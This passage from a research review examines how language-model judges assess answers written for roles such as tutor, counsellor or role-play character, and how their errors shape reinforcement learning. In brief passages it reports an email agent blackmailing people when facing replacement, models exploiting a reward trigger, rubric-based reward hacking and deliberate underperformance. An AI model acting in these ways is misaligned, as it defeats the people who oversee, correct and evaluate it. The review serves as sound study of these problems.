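for *m* correct points, *u* missing and *e* wrong. With two correct, one missing and one wrong, *q* is 4/7, or about 0.57. The judge earns this score only if its verdict is also right. Li and colleagues report improvements on all seven of their benchmarks. For a tutor, critiques by teachers could supply the points to cover, which would make it harder for the judge to substitute its own idea of a good reply. However, a preference label that favoured full solutions would still cancel the reward for a good critique that ended by choosing the hint.

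### Finding out which step failed

Suppose a judge with a tutoring prompt picks the full solution to the garden problem. Comparing its written reasoning with its verdict can show that the two disagree, but not whether the reasoning influenced the verdict. To find that out, a tester has to change one step and leave the others alone.

| Possible failure | What the tester changes | Result that would show it |
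|---|---|---|
| The judge wrote the wrong criteria | Replaces its rubric with one written by teachers | The judge now picks the hint |
| It misapplied the right criteria | Asks about one criterion at a time, without an overall verdict | It says that the full solution leaves more of the work to the pupil |
| Its verdict departed from the assessment | Replaces the critique with a correct one and has the judge continue from there | It still picks the full solution |

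The replacement critique might state that the full solution reveals the dimensions, that the tutor's criteria forbid this, and that the hint complies. If the judge then switches to the hint, its verdict depends on the critique, and the original mistake was in the criteria or how the judge applied them. If it still chooses the full solution, correcting its critiques won't fix its verdicts.

The edited critique has to be true. If it falsely claimed that the hint reveals the dimensions, a careful judge could check the reply and rightly ignore the claim, but its verdict would then seem to depart from the assessment. The tester would also need to control for wording and random variation. Some companies don't let users see or edit their models' full reasoning, so outside researchers could run the complete test only on open models.

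## Whether roles, personas and deployment contexts change verdicts as explicit criteria do

When a prompt names a role without listing its criteria, the judge has to infer them, which can reduce its accuracy. On the reversal pairs of Pitis and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo was about 15 points less accurate when a situation implied the criterion instead of stating it. The loss could be larger for a role such as "maths tutor", which implies several criteria with no rule for trading them off, because each of those situations implied only one.

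A developer can put a role into a judge's prompt by giving the judge a persona ("You are a strict maths teacher"), describing the user it should judge for ("The user is fourteen and behind in algebra"), or describing the assistant's role ("The assistant is a maths tutor"). These are easy to confuse, but they could lead to different verdicts on the garden problem, so a test of one is weak evidence about the others. A strict teacher who is only checking the dimensions would pass the full solution. A judge judging for the pupil might also choose the full solution, since the pupil asked for it. A judge assessing a tutor should choose the hint.

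### Giving the judge a persona

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, gave six personas to five small judge models, each with at most 14 billion parameters. One was a strict academic reviewer who penalises missing steps, and another a lenient teacher who gives partial credit. The other four focused mainly on practical use, logic, unsupported claims or helpfulness. The judges decided whether another model had correctly answered questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. In the quick setting they had to answer within 10 tokens (words or parts of words), and in the other they could reason for up to 8,192. Each accuracy figure in the table comes from 64,824 judgments.

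| Judge | Setting | No persona | Strict reviewer | Lenient teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Quick | 86.8% | 86.7% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Reasoning | 83.7% | 78.3% | 81.3% |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | Quick | 88.2% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | Reasoning | 87.6% | 75.7% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Quick | 87.6% | 89.0% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Quick | 89.5% | 89.4% | 89.4% |
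| Phi-4 (14B) | Quick | 89.6% | 89.8% | 89.3% |

The larger judges' steady scores across personas are consistent with following the prompt, which included the correct answer and told the judge to compare only the final answers and ignore the reasoning. If the correct answer is 40, a strict reviewer and a lenient teacher should both mark 42 as incorrect. Laddha and colleagues call the personas adversarial and count a steady score as a strength, which is reasonable for this task.

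The persona sometimes overrode the task for the weaker judges. Llama lost 10 points as the lenient teacher when it had to answer quickly, and the researchers suggest that it began accepting wrong answers when the attempt seemed reasonable. Phi-4-mini lost 12 points as the strict reviewer when it could reason first, but little more than one point when it had to answer quickly. Reasoning seems to have given an irrelevant persona more influence over Phi-4-mini, though it can help a judge apply a relevant criterion. It had the opposite effect on Llama, which became less sensitive to the lenient persona.

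Accuracy also doesn't reveal every changed verdict, because new mistakes and new correct answers can cancel out. Across the six personas, Qwen3-14B's accuracy in the quick setting varied by only 0.08 points, or about 50 judgments, but many more of its verdicts could have changed. In the same setting, Qwen3-4B was more accurate with every persona than with none, even though the strict and lenient personas should push its verdicts in opposite directions. Perhaps any extra instruction helped it, whatever the content.

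A persona should matter more where people in that role would mark an answer differently, such as one with a correct method but an arithmetic slip. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos et al., 2025) had a large Llama model score chatbot answers as 14 personas, including a child, a student, a professor and a chief executive, then trained small models to predict these scores from the ratings of ten judges with fixed rubrics. The predictions explained 69% of the variation in the student's scores but only 44% in the child's.

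The personas seem to have affected the scores, since identical scores would have been equally predictable. But Sprejer and colleagues point out that the child persona's scores may simply have been less consistent. No real children rated the answers, so the study can't show whether the persona moved the scores closer to those a child would give.

### Judging for a described user

A judge can assess an answer on a user's behalf without adopting that user's persona. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied how people informally test models on their own tasks, then automated the process for programming in *From Feelings to Metrics*. They described four users, from a beginner to an advanced developer. For each user, language models compared two answers to a coding problem on seven qualities, including clarity, tone and fit with the user's way of working. A correct program beat an incorrect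 one. Otherwise, the seven qualities, weighted by their importance to that user, decided the winner.

The table shows how often the first model in each pair won on 100 problems from an existing benchmark, before the researchers adapted the problems to the users.

| Models compared | Beginner | Intermediate learner | AI researcher | Advanced developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B | 3% | 1% | 8% | 91% |
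| GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o | 9% | 16% | 63% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma-3-4B | 48% | 53% | 48% | 66% |
| Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B | 54% | 62% | 53% | 38% |

The judges apparently compared the same answers for every user, since the problems stayed the same and each model answered each one once. If so, at least 88% of the verdicts on GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B reversed when the user changed from a beginner to an advanced developer. GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote longer, tutor-like explanations. A judge with a fixed preference for either style could not have produced these results.

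Two of the three judges were also the models being compared. With only the third judge, Qwen3-14B, GPT-5.1 still won 7% of the time for the beginner and 88% for the advanced developer. Weighting the seven qualities equally also made almost no difference, so the judges must have rated the qualities themselves differently for each user. They should do so if an explanation that is clear to an expert can confuse a beginner.

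This is strong evidence that a described user can change verdicts, but the descriptions gave the judges explicit criteria as well as a role. The beginner wants code that is "very clear and well-explained", and the advanced developer prefers "minimal guidance and concise outputs". Because these criteria were written out in the user's voice, the judges did not have to infer what a beginner needs.

A smaller test, with just 25 problems, suggests that the stated preferences mattered more than the level of expertise. The researchers built another profile from the videos of an expert programmer on YouTube who values simple, tutorial-style explanations. For this user, GPT-5.1 won 28% of comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 91% for the invented expert. A judge told only that the user is an advanced developer would have to guess which of these two users' preferences to apply.

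The win rates also don't show whether each reversal was right. A clear, short program might be the better answer for both users, and a judge that always chose the longer one for the beginner would then be relying on a stereotype. To check the verdicts, six graduate students compared pairs of answers on behalf of the beginner or the advanced developer. On the original problems, the students agreed with the language models 89.5% of the time and with each other 94.4%.

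Agreement was much lower on personalised prompts, in which a language model had rewritten the problem as the user might ask it. A beginner's version, for example, asked for a simple function, short explanations before each block of code and small experiments to try. The students agreed with the language models on 50.0% of these comparisons, and with each other on 40.0%.

Those two percentages come from very little data. The paper describes the personalised subset as 8 of 32 comparisons, but the counts in its results imply 10. By the counts in the results, pairs of students shared an average of fewer than two personalised comparisons, and 15 of the 24 comparisons between people came from one item that all six students saw. The standard deviation across pairs of students was 43 points.

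The language models agreed with each other on every personalised comparison, partly because Itzhak and colleagues had selected comparisons on which the models mostly agreed. The students said they sometimes skimmed the longer answers and found it hard to assess technical requests they didn't share or fully understand. The researchers call the personalised results inconclusive, which seems right.

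### Judging an assistant in a role

A tutor's criteria belong to the assistant's role, and may go against what the user wants. The closest tests come from role-play and counselling.

Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, tested whether judges can tell which reply better suits an assistant playing a character. Each item has a character profile, a conversation and two possible replies. The seven tasks cover storytelling, changes of scene, staying in character, following instructions, safety, coherence over several turns and keeping the user engaged. Three annotators, each with at least a master's degree in language processing, compared the replies.

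GPT-4o picked the annotators' choice about 69% of the time, GPT-5 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best general reward model that outputs only a number scored 71%. GPT-5's best task was instruction following (82%) and its worst was safety (60%). Judging from the percentages, each task had only 50 to 71 pairs, so smaller differences between tasks could easily be chance.

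A preference for general helpfulness is probably not the main reason these scores are low. Ding and colleagues kept a pair only if the chosen reply was better in at least one respect and no worse in any other, and they also applied general standards such as helpfulness and correctness. That filter would probably have removed the garden problem and many of the other conflict cases that matter most for a tutor.

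Another explanation is that the judges lacked the annotators' criteria. Their prompt contained the character profile and a one-sentence list of factors to consider, such as consistency and plot progression, with no definitions or priorities. The researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model, RoleRM, which scored 88%. The people who ranked its training examples had a page of guidelines that penalized wordy replies, typically those over about 80 words. If the benchmark's annotators had similar standards, some of the roughly 20-point gap would come from criteria the general judges didn't have. But RoleRM was also trained on more than 200,000 pairs ranked by people, so the comparison doesn't show how much the guidelines alone would have helped.

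Counselling resembles tutoring more closely, because a counsellor often has to guide a client towards a conclusion instead of supplying it. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from 118 cases of cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment that helps people examine their thoughts and change their behaviour. Each case has six sessions, and the judge sees the latest exchange and summaries of what has happened so far. The preferred reply is the counsellor's original one. Language models wrote the alternatives, with subtle faults based on 21 kinds of negative experience that therapy clients have reported, such as a therapist who doesn't listen.

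Some of the cases came from a synthetic dataset, so calling these therapists' preferences is a slight simplification. But three licensed practitioners checked 200 pairs and chose the original reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of them. On the full set of 6,948 pairs, GPT-4o-mini chose it 83.7% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 78.0%. The best reward model that outputs only a number scored 86.5%, close to the lowest practitioner's 86%.

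The judges did worse in a second test, in which the original reply had to beat four alternatives. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell to 62.7%. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that comparing pairs overstates how well judges capture therapeutic preferences. But a fall is expected, because a judge that is right 83.7% of the time against one alternative would be right against all four only 49% of the time if its errors were independent. The practitioners didn't take this harder test, so there is no human score for comparison.

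The researchers also tried several ways to improve the judges without retraining them. The table shows the effect of giving the judges retrieved material about the therapy and of having them reason step by step.

| Judge | Test | Role description only | With therapy material | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | One alternative | 83.7% | 85.8% | 82.8% |
| | Four alternatives | 62.7% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
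| Qwen2.5-7B | One alternative | 78.6% | 80.4% | 78.8% |
| | Four alternatives | 55.8% | 60.3% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | One alternative | 65.1% | 69.5% | 50.3% |
| | Four alternatives | 40.0% | 48.1% | 25.4% |

The therapy material helped in every case, by 2 to 8 points, and it helped the weakest judge most. This gain is the closest these studies come to measuring what a bare role description leaves out. It is probably an underestimate, because background material about a therapy is less specific than criteria for the reply being judged. Reasoning mostly made these judges worse, although it had helped other judges check stated rubric items. One possible explanation is that reasoning can help a judge apply a criterion but can't supply missing professional knowledge. The judges here were small or older models, and stronger ones may already know enough about the therapy.

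Like the role-play test, the counselling test has few obvious conflicts between what suits the role and what makes a reply good in general. For example, a reply that shows the counsellor wasn't listening would also be poor from a friend. Judges had more trouble with steps specific to therapy. For the top three generative judges and the top three reward models that output only a score, average accuracy was about 65% on setting an agenda, defining objectives and the weekly review, but above 76% on summaries and homework. The researchers suggest that the first three steps depend more on context. Judges may also be applying a general idea of a good, sympathetic reply, and so giving too little credit to a counsellor who stops to set an agenda.

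Neither benchmark tested the judges with the role description removed, so it is unclear how many of the correct verdicts depended on the role.

### When the role changes what is safe

The user and the setting can also determine whether an answer is safe. The maximum dose of a painkiller is routine information for a pharmacist but could endanger someone in crisis. A judge that applies the same safety standard to every user and setting would either penalise a useful answer or approve a dangerous one.

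The counselling benchmark includes harms that depend on the client's circumstances. On average, the same six models were right on 85.8% of pairs in which the fault was misconduct by the therapist, such as judging the client, and 79.4% of pairs in which it was a harmful effect of the treatment, such as a loss of hope. Misconduct is often visible in the reply itself, but whether a reply has a harmful effect depends on how the particular client would take it. The gap is consistent with judges finding harm harder to recognise when it depends on the person, though the harmful effects may also have been written more subtly.

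However, Zhou and colleagues didn't show the judges the same reply with a different client, and the safety pairs in the role-play benchmark don't vary the setting either. Alloula and colleagues kept the content fixed but changed the written policy, not the user. A judge that follows a policy permitting dosage information for pharmacists might still fail to infer that permission when told only that the user is a pharmacist.

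### Unclear roles and human baselines

A judge can follow its role and still have low agreement with people if the role is too vague to settle the question. If 60% of teachers would choose the hint and 40% the full solution, two teachers picked at random would agree only 52% of the time, and no judge could agree with teachers more than 60% of the time on average.

The same reasoning gives a ceiling for any judge. Let *p*_*k* be the share of people who would give verdict *k*. Two people then agree with probability

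*s* = Σ_*k* *p*_*k*²

The best a judge can do is to give the most common verdict every time. With three possible verdicts (either answer or a tie), its average agreement with people can't exceed

(1 + √(6*s* − 2)) / 3

On the personalised coding prompts, *s* was 0.40, which puts the ceiling at about 54%, and the judges reached 50.0% agreement. On the original prompts, *s* was 0.944, which puts the ceiling at about 97%, and the judges reached 89.5%. Taken at face value, the judges came closer to the ceiling on the personalised prompts, even though their agreement there was much lower. The personalised sample is far too small to rely on, but the calculation shows why 50% agreement can't be counted as disobedience without taking the *s* of 0.40 into account.

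An unclear role is a less convincing explanation for the judges' errors in role-play. After the researchers evened out the style of the replies, human annotators disagreed on only 2.8% of pairs, so people could evidently tell which reply was better, while the general judges got about 30% wrong. However, filtering made human agreement look higher, because only 172 of every 1,000 initial pairs were kept and many of the discarded pairs presumably had no clear winner. In counselling, GPT-4o-mini scored only about 2 points below the lowest-scoring practitioner, so the gap to explain is much smaller.

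It also matters which people judge, because the graduate students who judged for a beginner were guessing someone else's needs, just as the language models were. Beginners should judge what helps a beginner, and teachers should judge how a tutor should act. If teachers disagree, the school has to choose an answer before it can fault a judge for giving a different one.

A better test would keep two answers fixed and change only the relationship between the assistant and the user, such as tutor, colleague, friend or clinician. No published benchmark seems to do this. The coding study comes closest, but it changed the user's stated preferences along with the user. Suitable pairs should be easy to write. If someone complains of sleeping badly, a friend might sympathize and describe a similar week, while a clinician should ask how long the problem has lasted. For some relationships, neither answer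 would be clearly better, as a friend might reasonably give either reply to the garden problem. The test should exclude those cases or accept both verdicts.

A study could measure how much accuracy is lost without explicit criteria by having AI judges and people with experience of the role compare the same answers under two prompts, one that only names the role and one that also lists its criteria. Suppose the role is a tutor, and the AI judge is right 90% of the time with the criteria and 60% with the role alone, while teachers are right 95% and 75% of the time. About 20 points of the judge's 30-point loss would then be due to the vagueness of the role, since teachers lose 20 points too, and better criteria could fix that part. The other 10 would be due to the judge's weaker grasp of what a tutor does. A third prompt without any role would show whether naming the role had helped at all.

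## What happens when the verdicts train a model for a role

If a judge misreads a tutor's role and its verdict is used as a training reward, the model that wrote the answer is trained on the mistake. Many such mistakes may only slow the model's learning, or they may teach it the opposite of its role. The outcome depends largely on how often the judge follows the given criteria when they conflict with its own default preferences.

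### The threshold at one half

Suppose a model in training writes both the hint and the full solution to the garden problem, and a judge compares them under a tutor's criteria. The winner earns a reward of 1 and the loser 0. Let *p* be the share of conflict cases in which the judge obeys the criteria. The hint's reward minus the solution's is then +1 with probability *p* and −1 with probability 1 − *p*, so the average difference is

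*p* · 1 + (1 − *p*) · (−1) = 2*p* − 1

If *p* is 1/3, the average is −1/3, and training makes full solutions more likely even though the judge sometimes rewards hints. The judge that scored 90% in the earlier example followed its criteria in only a third of conflicts, so a developer could choose it for its accuracy and still train the tutor away from giving hints. The safety judges changed about 5% of their verdicts when more than 15% had to change, so they probably followed their criteria in no more than a third of conflicts either.

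Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, found the same threshold in a simplified mathematical model of GRPO. In their model, a checker accepts good answers at one rate (TPR) and bad answers at another (FPR), and the direction of training depends only on

*J* = TPR − FPR

For the judge above, the hint wins at rate *p* and the solution at rate 1 − *p*, so *J* is 2*p* − 1. If *b* is the share of bad answers the model writes, η the learning rate and σ the spread of the rewards, then

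d*b*/d*t* = −η (*J*/σ) *b*²(1 − *b*)²

Training moves *b* towards 0 when *J* is positive and towards 1 when it is negative. With enough training, a judge with *p* = 1/3 would therefore produce a tutor that almost always gives the solution, not one that hints a third of the time. A judge with *p* = 0.6 would eventually produce a tutor that hints, but the training would be slow. Rad and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems, adding artificial errors to the rewards. The model's accuracy on new problems rose when *J* was positive and fell when *J* was negative.

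*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) derives the same factor for models that learn from comparisons. It also shows that a judge's bias towards the first answer makes training noisier but doesn't change its average direction, as long as the order of the answers is unrelated to their content. A steady preference for full solutions does change the average direction.

### When the assumptions fail

The threshold of one half applies when wins and losses are the same size. If the judge gives scores, the hint might score 1 point higher than the solution when the judge obeys and 3 points lower when it doesn't. The hint then has the higher average score only if *p* is above 3/4. GRPO reduces this imbalance by rescaling the rewards within each group of answers.

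It also assumes that the judge must choose between two answers. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues instead used judges that accept or reject a single conversation, with a penalty λ for rejection. Suppose pupils succeed 90% of the time after solutions and 60% after hints, as before, and the judges accept every hint but reject only a third of the solutions. The average reward is then 0.9 − λ/3 for giving solutions and 0.6 for hinting, so hinting is better if λ is above 0.9. In a stricter version that the researchers also tried, the reward for a rejected conversation is −λ, however well the pupil does. The average reward for giving solutions falls to 0.6 − λ/3, so any penalty makes hinting better. A judge that misses most violations can therefore still be used to train a tutor, provided it rarely rejects good tutoring.

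The most doubtful assumption is that the errors are independent. A judge might follow the tutor's criteria in every algebra problem and in no geometry problem. If two-thirds of the conflicts are in algebra, the average is still positive, at +1/3, but the model can learn to give hints in algebra and solutions in geometry. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias, and random noise. A default preference is part of the bias, which training can exploit.

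How much a checker's errors harm training depends heavily on how predictable they are. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a checker wrongly accepted answers that contained a particular trigger. When one trigger always got answers accepted, training collapsed. When it succeeded 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely, and at 50% the model no longer exploited it.

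Persistent errors don't always do visible damage, though. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 programming tasks, using either the original tests, which accept some wrong programs every time, or a much larger set of extra tests. After 400 steps, the main model's pass rate on new tasks was only 0.20 percentage points higher with the extra tests. The original tests seemed to reward mistakes the model already made, without making them more common. That is less reassuring for a tutor, because general models already often give full solutions, as did the model Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues started from.

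A judge can apply every item of a rubric correctly and still train the wrong behaviour. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which 90.2% of the rubric's weight rewarded an answer for including something. After training, a judge with the rubric preferred the new model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. The new answers were also less accurate, which nobody writing a reasonable rubric would want. Without that loss of accuracy, the disagreement would prove little, because judges without a rubric follow their default preferences. A tutor's most distinctive criterion is to leave something out, so it would carry little weight in a rubric like this.

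### A model that grades its own answers

*SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) had one model, Qwen3.6-27B, write training tasks, grade its own answers and learn from the grades. The outside standard was a Model Spec, a document about how the model should behave, which the researchers adapted partly from Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

The model wrote pairs of tasks that differed in one fact that changed the right behaviour, such as whether an agent had authorisation to act. It also wrote a rubric for each task, then checked that the rubric agreed with the spec and that each pair was hard enough for the model to fail at least one of the two tasks. The resulting 7,137 pairs resemble reversal pairs, except that the model has to write a suitable answer instead of choosing one.

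The reward in reinforcement learning was

*R* = *R*_rubric × *R*_spec

where *R*_rubric is the share of rubric items the answer meets and *R*_spec the share of the spec's eight sections it complies with. An answer that meets four of five items and complies with six sections earns 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

Training reduced the model's score for carrying out harmful requests from 22.6 to 14.9 on AgentHarm, a test of agents that use tools. Its score on harmless tasks with the same tools stayed at about 77, so the model had not simply learned to refuse. In scenarios where an email agent is about to be replaced, the rate of blackmail and other unethical acts fell from 79.1% to 9.0%.

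Neither reward was enough alone. After training with only the spec, the harm score rose to 26.7, above where it started. After training with only the rubrics, it fell to 16.1, but the email agent hardly improved. If the same holds for roles, a general description of good tutoring would make a poor reward without criteria for the particular request.

The content of the spec also mattered. When the researchers removed its chapter on helpfulness, the score on harmless tasks fell to 66.8, because the shorter document had no trade-off rule that gave the model a reason to help.

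SIGMA shows that a judge's verdicts can teach behaviour that depends on the situation, at least in safety. But the researchers don't report how often the trained model handled both tasks in a pair correctly, and none of the tests changes a social role. The judge also applied rubrics it had written itself, so it seldom had to follow a standard that might conflict with its preferences. Zhang and colleagues warn that the method amplifies the model's interpretation of the spec. If the model considered a worked solution good teaching, it could write that preference into the rubric, reward worked solutions and learn to give them more often.

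### Norms that the prompt leaves unstated

Cultural norms are a closer parallel to roles, because the same act can be polite in one setting and rude in another. In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) built social scenarios from 19 cultures in which the model must infer the relevant custom from the setting. In one, colleagues at a German workplace give someone a farewell gift, and the appropriate answer is to open it in front of them. General reward models preferred a polite answer suggesting thanking everyone and opening the gift later in private.

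The researchers trained their own reward models on pairs of answers that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored from 1 to 5 after being given the norm. The reward models themselves aren't given the norm, and they output only a number. On a sample of 100 answers, GPT-5.6 Sol's scores agreed with people's about as well as two people's scores agreed with each other.

Yuan and colleagues first used the reward models to pick the best of several answers. On CultureForest, a benchmark from earlier work, a random pick from 16 answers scored 56.9 on average. All seven general reward models did worse than that, and worse with 16 answers to choose from than with 8. This is the pattern to expect when 2*p* − 1 is negative, because a wider choice gives a misguided preference more to work with. The 4-billion-parameter CRISP model scored 60.2. (On NormCompass, the researchers' own test, most of the general models did beat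 a random pick.)

They then trained models with these rewards. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B.

| Reward used in training | NormCompass (1 to 5) | CultureForest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.27 | 56.2 |
| Skywork, a general reward model | 3.52 | 24.0 |
| CuSiR, a generative judge | 3.08 | 24.5 |
| CRISP | 3.69 | 57.6 |
| CRISP with a reward for relying on the norm | 3.86 | 60.3 |

The CuSiR row is the most relevant to generative judges. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored each answer for cultural fit, social fit and politeness, and its prompt for cultural fit included the correct norm. Training on its scores still made all three models in the study worse on both tests. The judge may have misapplied the norm, or the other two scores may have outweighed the score for cultural fit, for example if the judge found opening the gift in private more polite. The judge is also a small,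 old model used in a competitor's version of the method, so a current judge might do much better.

CRISP's gains are less reliable on CultureForest than on NormCompass. GPT-5.6 Sol both labelled the training data and graded the NormCompass results, while CultureForest uses a different grader. On CultureForest, CRISP alone added 1.4 points for Qwen3-4B, nothing for Qwen3-8B and 11.9 points for a third model. Training also made answers worse where the original model had already identified the norm clearly.

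A model can thus learn unstated norms from a reward model that has already learned them. CRISP stores the norms in its weights, so a school with its own tutoring policy would have to collect data and train again. The study also didn't test the same scenario in cultures with opposite customs, which would have shown whether the model had learned when each custom applies.

### Teaching one model two roles

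Even a perfect judge might not teach a model to tell roles apart. Suppose half the training requests come from pupils and half from colleagues, and the judge always rewards hints for pupils and solutions for colleagues. If the model ignores who is asking, hints and solutions earn it the same reward on average, so training favors neither. The model has to notice the role before it can learn from the rewards which reply suits whom.

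*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) reports a failure of this kind. The researchers rewarded a model for omitting certain ingredients from its answers under a first-person framing and for including them under a third-person framing. Whenever one behaviour improved, the other got worse, and neither stabilised. The final model scored 91.0% on third-person knowledge but omitted the ingredients in only about 3% of first-person cases, roughly the same as at the start. Training on SIGMA's paired tasks worked better, perhaps because its model was large, reasoned before answering and saw thousands of different situations.

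The tutoring studies avoid the problem by training for only one role. *PEARL* and the work of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues reward good tutoring throughout, and RewardAnything's safety case study used one principle and never its opposite. *NormGym* (2026) trains models on social norms with labels taken directly from a simulated environment, which rules out judge errors but also prevents the study from measuring them. No published study seems to train a model on the rubrics of several roles and then test it on conflict cases. For the garden problem, that test would give the trained model the same request twice, once from a pupil and once from a colleague, and count only the pairs in which it gave the pupil a hint and the colleague the solution.

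### The case for standards based on roles

All of this assumes that a role's standards are the right thing to train towards. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) defend that assumption against the common view that AI systems should satisfy people's preferences. They argue that it is often unclear which preferences a system should serve, because preferences change over time, vary with context and depend on other people's norms. For example, a pupil who wants the answer tonight may wish next month that the tutor had refused to give it.

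Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that annotators who compare chatbot answers are usually judging how good an answer is of its kind, by criteria such as helpfulness or truthfulness, rather than reporting what they would enjoy. Such judgments are unlikely to hold in other contexts. The researchers therefore propose that a system should meet standards appropriate to its role, negotiated by the people it affects. For example, teachers, parents and pupils could agree on what a tutor should do even if they agreed on little else.

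They do accept a single numerical reward in narrow settings where people know how to weigh their values, such as solving maths homework. The garden problem suggests that even homework is less simple when the assistant is a tutor.

*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2025) gives the idea a basis in psychology. It describes relationships by how much care, exchange, authority or sex people expect them to involve. Its main example is a chatbot that tells a lonely, depressed user that it can't discuss personal matters and suggests seeking help elsewhere. That reply would seem badly wrong from a mental health screener but might be a sensible limit for a maths tutor. In earlier research with American participants, the norms people attached to a relationship predicted their moral judgments better than genetic relatedness or social closeness did.

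This suggests that people's ideas of each role are similar enough to write down. As Earp and colleagues stress, it doesn't show that those ideas are right. Patients once expected doctors to decide for them, and a rubric based on those expectations would have rewarded answers that many patients would now resent.

### What a rubric can't include

A more basic objection is that a role covers only part of what one person owes another. The rest depends on their history, the trust between them and who they are. A tutor who has promised to go through the solution with a pupil on Friday owes that pupil something other tutors don't.

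Earp and colleagues provide much of the material for this objection, though they don't direct it at rubrics. Their own account explains norms by what the norms achieve. They contrast it with an approach associated with the philosopher Stephen Darwall, which starts from the rights and duties people acknowledge to each other. Current AI systems, they say, can only simulate that acknowledgement. They add that human attention means something partly because it is limited, whereas a chatbot can attend to any number of users at once.

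A natural reply is that a rubric can refer to particular facts. For example, the rubric could require the tutor to keep its earlier promises, and the prompt could state that the tutor promised the full solution after three attempts and that the pupil has now made four. A judge that follows its criteria should then prefer the full solution. Judges already receive some history of this kind. In the counselling benchmark they saw summaries of earlier sessions, and *PEARL*'s judge reads the whole tutoring conversation. The reply seems right for duties that depend on facts about the past.

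However, it works only for facts that somebody records. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) turned a constitution into rubric items but left out deliberate underperformance, because a single response can't reveal it without a baseline for what the model can do. A single response also can't show whether a tutor deserves a pupil's trust, which depends on conduct over months. Training on short episodes can even remove behavior that unfolds over longer periods. The tutor model in *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) learned to ask pupils for more justification but stopped gradually withdrawing support, because each training conversation covered only one problem. Longer episodes might solve this, but they would cost more.

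Whoever writes the rubric also has to decide in advance which facts matter. A tutor might reasonably go easier on a pupil whose grandmother has just died, but few schools would think to put that in a rubric. An item such as "take the pupil's circumstances into account" would cover it, but the judge would then have to decide what the circumstances call for, and would again rely on its default preferences.

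Accountability is even harder to write into a rubric. A rubric can reward an AI tutor for apologising after it breaks a promise, but it can't make the tutor answerable for breaking it. This may not matter much for a tutor, because the school can answer to the pupil instead. It matters more for an AI companion, because the user mostly wants the relationship, and the company controls both what the companion promises and whether it keeps its promises. Earp and colleagues cite Replika, a companion app that stopped returning its users' sexual advances after an update. A rubric that rewarded loyalty would not have prevented this, because the company could have rewritten the rubric too.
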